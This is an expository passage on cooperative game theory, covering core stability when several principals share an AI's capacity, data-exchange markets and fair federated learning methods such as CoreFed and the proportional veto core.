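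Suppose principals 1 and 2 value only project A and principal 3 values only project B, each at 1 per unit. The product of their utilities is largest with two units on A and one on B, which gives them utilities of (2, 2, 1). Maximizing the sum of utilities would put everything into A, and principal 3 would leave. Equalizing utilities would give everyone 1.5, and principals 1 and 2 would leave together.

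To see why the product works, let x* be the plan that maximizes it. Moving slightly from x* towards any other affordable plan z cannot raise the product, and for linear utilities this implies

Σ uᵢ(z)/uᵢ(x*) ≤ n.

If a coalition S could block x*, we could multiply its plan by n/|S|. N would have enough capacity for the enlarged plan, and each member of S would get more than n/|S| times their utility under x*. For these |S| members alone, the ratios of new to old utility would add up to more than n, a contradiction.

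The product rule can pick a vector outside the core when a project has a cap. Suppose principals 1 and 2 share a project that can use only one unit and gives each of them 1, and each of the three principals also has a private project worth 1 per unit. The product rule fills the shared project and divides the other two units so that everyone gets 4/3. But principals 1 and 2 could leave, fill the shared project, split their remaining unit and get 1.5 each. The vector (1.5, 1.5, 1) is in the core. The balancedness proof covers this case, although it doesn't show how to find the vector.

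### If the other shares keep working

When no project harms anyone, a departing coalition does worst if outsiders stay idle. The assumption that they stay idle is also accurate if those who leave lose access to whatever the others produce. If they keep access, leaving becomes more attractive.

Suppose three principals each control one unit of an AI's capacity. Each unit spent on a common project gives every principal 2/3, while each unit spent on a private project gives 1 to that project's owner and nothing to the others. If all three units go to the common project, everyone gets 2. This is stable if the principals outside a breakaway group leave their units idle, because a principal acting alone gets 1 and a pair gets 4/3 each.

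Now suppose one principal leaves and the other two keep running the common project, which is still their best choice. The one who left gets 7/3, with 4/3 coming from the other two's work and 1 from a private project. To prevent this, a plan has to give each principal at least 7/3, for a total of 7. Three units can produce only 6, so no plan is stable. This game satisfies all three conditions of the proof, so the proof's conclusion depends on the assumption that the remaining shares sit idle when a principal leaves.

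### When each project harms someone

Now let each project cost the third principal h per unit, and return to the assumption that outside shares stay idle.

| Payoff per unit | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 12 | 1 | 1 | −h |
| Project 13 | 1 | −h | 1 |
| Project 23 | −h | 1 | 1 |

Every pair can still secure (2, 2, 2) by putting its two units into its own project. N cannot, because each unit of capacity now adds 2 − h to the total payoff, so three units give at most 6 − 3h, which is less than 6 for any h above 0. The game is therefore no longer balanced.

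The core stays nonempty at higher values of h. A pair can give each member 2 but no more, so it blocks any vector that gives both less than 2. In a core vector, at most one principal can therefore get less than 2, and that principal must get at least 1, the payoff from working alone. The total is then at least 5, which requires 6 − 3h ≥ 5, or h ≤ 1/3.

This is also sufficient. When N uses all three units, principal 1 loses h from each unit spent on project 23 and gains 1 from every other unit. Principal 1's payoff is therefore 3 minus (1 + h) times the capacity spent on project 23, and the same holds for each other principal with the project that excludes them. By choosing how much capacity each project gets, N can divide the total of 6 − 3h in any way that gives nobody more than 3. If h is at most 1/3, N can give two principals at least 2 and the other at least 1. The core is therefore nonempty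 exactly when h ≤ 1/3.

For h = 0.2, N can spend 1.5 units on project 12 and 0.75 on each of the others. Principals 1 and 2 each get 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.15 = 2.1, and principal 3 gets 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.3 = 1.2. Every pair contains someone who gets more than 2, no principal can get more than 1 alone, and N cannot raise the total above 5.4. So (2.1, 2.1, 1.2) is in the core.

Treating everyone equally isn't stable, because one unit on each project gives each principal 1.8, and any pair would leave to get 2 each. At h = 0.2, every core vector gives two principals more than the third, who gets at most 1.4, even though all three have identical positions in the game.

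Billera's unequal weights can show that this core is nonempty. Suppose principal 3 has three hours and the others have one hour each, and every coalition uses the same amount of time from each member. Principal 3 then has time left over even after the others have used all of theirs, so every balanced collection of coalitions smaller than N includes the coalition of principal 3 alone. These collections can secure at most (2, 2, 1), which N can match if and only if h ≤ 1/3.

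The figure of 1/3 assumes that the remaining principal's share stays idle when a pair leaves. If the pair instead expects the worst, it must assume that the remaining principal could put one unit into a project that harms either member, so neither can count on more than 2 − h. The equal plan, with one unit on each project, gives everyone exactly 2 − h, so no pair has a reason to leave and the plan is in the core for every h up to 2. The pair may be too pessimistic, though, because a unit that harms one member benefits the other.

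### Competitors who exchange data

Companies can also harm outsiders by improving their products together. The data exchanges that Song and colleagues study are balanced when outsiders are unaffected. They suspected that exchanges among competitors were unlikely to be stable, and suggested that rules for splitting the gains might help. Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues confirmed both points for some markets in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026). In their model, better data makes a firm's predictions more accurate, and firms compete for a fixed pool of customers. A departing coalition expects the remaining firms to share all their data with one another, which is the worst response it can face.

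Suppose there are three firms. Each firm's accuracy equals the amount of data it receives from the others, and its market share is proportional to its accuracy. If two firms exchange data only with each other, the third receives nothing and loses all its customers. The pair can divide the market in any proportion by adjusting how much data each sends the other. This is the division game with K = 1, and its core is empty. A full exchange gives each firm a third of the market, but any two firms can leave and get half the market each.

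The temptation is smaller with more firms. Tang and colleagues calculate that with three firms, some coalition can always improve all its members' shares by a factor of 1.5, and that this factor falls towards about 1.21 as the number of firms grows.

If all customers choose the most accurate firm, and firms that tie for first place split the market equally, a stable exchange always exists. In the three-firm case, firms 1 and 2 can exchange all their data and take half the market each. Firm 3 can offer firm 1 a tie, which still leaves firm 1 with half, or sole first place, which leaves firm 3 with nothing, so neither offer benefits both firms. When market shares respond gradually to accuracy, firm 3 can give firm 1 all its data and ask for very little back, and both gain. Tang and colleagues show that requiring every coalition to divide its revenue equally restores a core, because a successful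 firm then loses by joining a weak one.

### Data owners who train one model

In federated learning, several data owners train one model together without handing over their data. Each owner computes changes to the model from its own data, and a server combines the changes. All the owners use the resulting model, so it is a shared good, but its quality differs from owner to owner.

Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, adapted the core to this setting. An owner's utility uᵢ(θ) from a model θ is a constant minus the model's average error on that owner's data. A coalition S blocks θ if there is another model θ′ with

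(|S|/n) uᵢ(θ′) ≥ uᵢ(θ) for every member i of S,

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. Two of three owners can therefore block only with a model that is at least 1.5 times as good for both of them. For linear utilities, this scaling has the same effect as giving a coalition |S| of n units of capacity, because a plan two thirds as large is worth two thirds as much. For a trained model it is a convention, since two thirds of the data rarely produce exactly two thirds of the utility.

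The existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the map that sends each model θ to the models d that maximize the sum of the ratios uᵢ(d)/uᵢ(θ). By the theorem, some model θ is one of its own maximizers. When d = θ, every ratio is 1 and the sum is n, so no model can make the sum larger than n. A coalition S that blocked θ would need a ratio of at least n/|S| for every member and a larger one for at least one member, which would push the sum above n. The proof requires that the utilities be continuous and that the models maximizing any weighted sum of them form a convex set.

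When utilities are concave, as in linear and logistic regression, maximizing their product gives a core-stable model. The training method, CoreFed, maximizes the product by giving more weight to updates from owners whose utility is low. Chaudhury and colleagues compared it with FedAvg, the standard method of averaging the owners' models, on census records (Adult), handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives the utilities of three owners.

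| Data | FedAvg | CoreFed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.59, 0.77, 1.46 | 2.62, 0.90, 1.53 |
| MNIST | 0.34, 0.29, 0.92 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.63, 1.40, 0.51 | 0.73, 1.35, 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.25, 3.25, 3.46 | 1.63, 3.17, 3.32 |
| CIFAR-10, noise in two owners' data | 3.28, 3.30, 1.42 | 3.26, 3.27, 1.95 |

Two of the FedAvg models do not meet the definition. On Adult, CoreFed's model is better for all three owners, so together they would block FedAvg's model. With the larger network, the first owner alone can block FedAvg's model, because a third of 1.63 is more than 0.25.

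The experiments give weaker evidence that CoreFed's own models are stable. In every test by Chaudhury and colleagues, the ratios of FedAvg's utilities to CoreFed's add up to less than the number of owners. This rules out only FedAvg's model as an alternative, and a coalition could choose many others. For neural networks, whose utilities are not concave, the theory covers only models close to the trained one.

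The definition also depends on the constant in the utility function. If errors range from 0 to 3 and the constant is 3, utilities range from 0 to 3, and a coalition may well find a model 1.5 times as good. With a constant of 30, utilities range from 27 to 30, and no coalition smaller than N could block anything.

Two years later, Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, showed that the guarantee can fail completely without concave utilities. In their example, the possible models lie on a line. One owner can use only models near the left end, and the other only models near the right end. Each owner could get a utility of 1 from some model, but every model gives at least one of them 0. These utilities are not concave, because a model halfway between the two ends is useless to both owners.

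Their solution replaces utilities with rankings and uses the proportional veto core, described in connection with majority control. A stable model then exists under very weak assumptions. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses the same idea to combine several people's preferences into one policy for an AI system.

The new training method starts from FedAvg's model, generates alternatives that would suit each owner better, and lets the owners take turns eliminating those they like least. In tests with 100 owners and rotated CIFAR-10 images, the worst-placed owner ranked the final model above 95% of the candidates when the owners' data were most alike, compared with 88% for FedAvg and 89% for CoreFed. When the data differed most, the figures were 85%, 79% and 81%. Total utility was about the same for all the methods. The ranks apply only to candidates generated near FedAvg's model, and they don't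 measure how much better one model is than another.

### Who sets the shares and who can leave with them

The balancedness proof also works for unequal shares. If principal i holds bᵢ units, the combined plan uses at most the sum of all the bᵢ, so the core is nonempty however the shares are divided. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one division to another, although the division largely determines who gets what. When principals 1 and 2 valued only project A and principal 3 only project B, equal shares led to (2, 2, 1). If principal 3 holds two of the three units, the same reasoning gives (1, 1, 2), which is just as stable.

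The size of an equal share depends on who counts as a principal. If principal 3 registers as two organisations and the three units are divided equally among four, principal 3 controls 1.5 units instead of 1. Shares could be based on contributions instead. Chaudhury and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an owner's weight could be the amount of data it provides, but this rewards quantity even when the data are poor or duplicate what others have.

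Data exchanges offer another standard, reciprocity, under which each participant's benefit must equal the credit they earn by helping others. Sharing everything is core-stable when sharing costs nothing and harms nobody, while sharing nothing is trivially fair (*On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, 2024). Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, studied how hard it is to achieve both stability and fairness. If credit follows the Shapley value, an efficient algorithm finds a stable and almost reciprocal exchange when the datasets overlap, so that each adds less once the others are available. When the datasets complement one another, the problem is PPAD-hard.

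The model also assumes that a coalition can take its capacity with it when it leaves. A principal who owns chips can do this, but one whose share is an entry in a company's accounts may have only a legal claim. If a single operator holds the model and can refuse to run it for a breakaway group, smaller coalitions can secure nothing, and even very unequal plans become stable. If a majority can seize everyone's capacity, the problems of majority control return. The training thresholds also return if projects need a minimum amount of computing power.

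Leaving may also carry a penalty, which *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* suggests modelling by subtracting a fixed amount from what each member of a departing coalition can get. In the example with harmful projects, a penalty of 0.1 per member raises the largest harm compatible with a nonempty core from 1/3 to about 0.43. If the penalty is at least h, the equal plan is also stable. The same paper suggests subsidising the grand coalition's budget, which would also help keep the core nonempty.

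### Values that forbid an act

Some principals may consider a project forbidden, for example because it involves surveillance or weapons. Whether these values fit the assumption about mixtures depends on how the principal compares plans that include the project.

Suppose a principal values project A at 1 per unit and loses 3 if the AI does any work on project B. A plan with one unit of A is worth 1, and so is a plan with four units of A and one unit of B. The average of these plans has 2.5 units of A and half a unit of B, and it is worth −0.5. The principal finds the average worse than either plan because half a unit of B causes the same loss as a whole unit.

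A stricter principal may find every plan that includes project B equally unacceptable. These preferences satisfy the assumption about mixtures, because an average of two permitted plans is still permitted, and a mixture of a permitted plan and a forbidden one is no worse than the forbidden one. But they violate the condition that other people's projects do no harm, since the combined plan can include work on B by coalitions that the principal never joined.

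The assumption that the others' shares sit idle after a principal leaves is especially doubtful when that principal objects to certain work no matter who does it. It implies that the work stops when the principal leaves, but the others would probably continue it with their own shares. The principal would then gain little by leaving, and may prefer to stay and bargain for limits.

If B is the only project that harms anyone, a charter can remove it from the list for every coalition, including any that leave. The remaining game has a nonempty core if it meets the other two conditions, though those who wanted B are worse off. This solution does not suit the example with three projects, where each project harms somebody. If each principal could remove the project that harms them, the AI would have nothing left to do.
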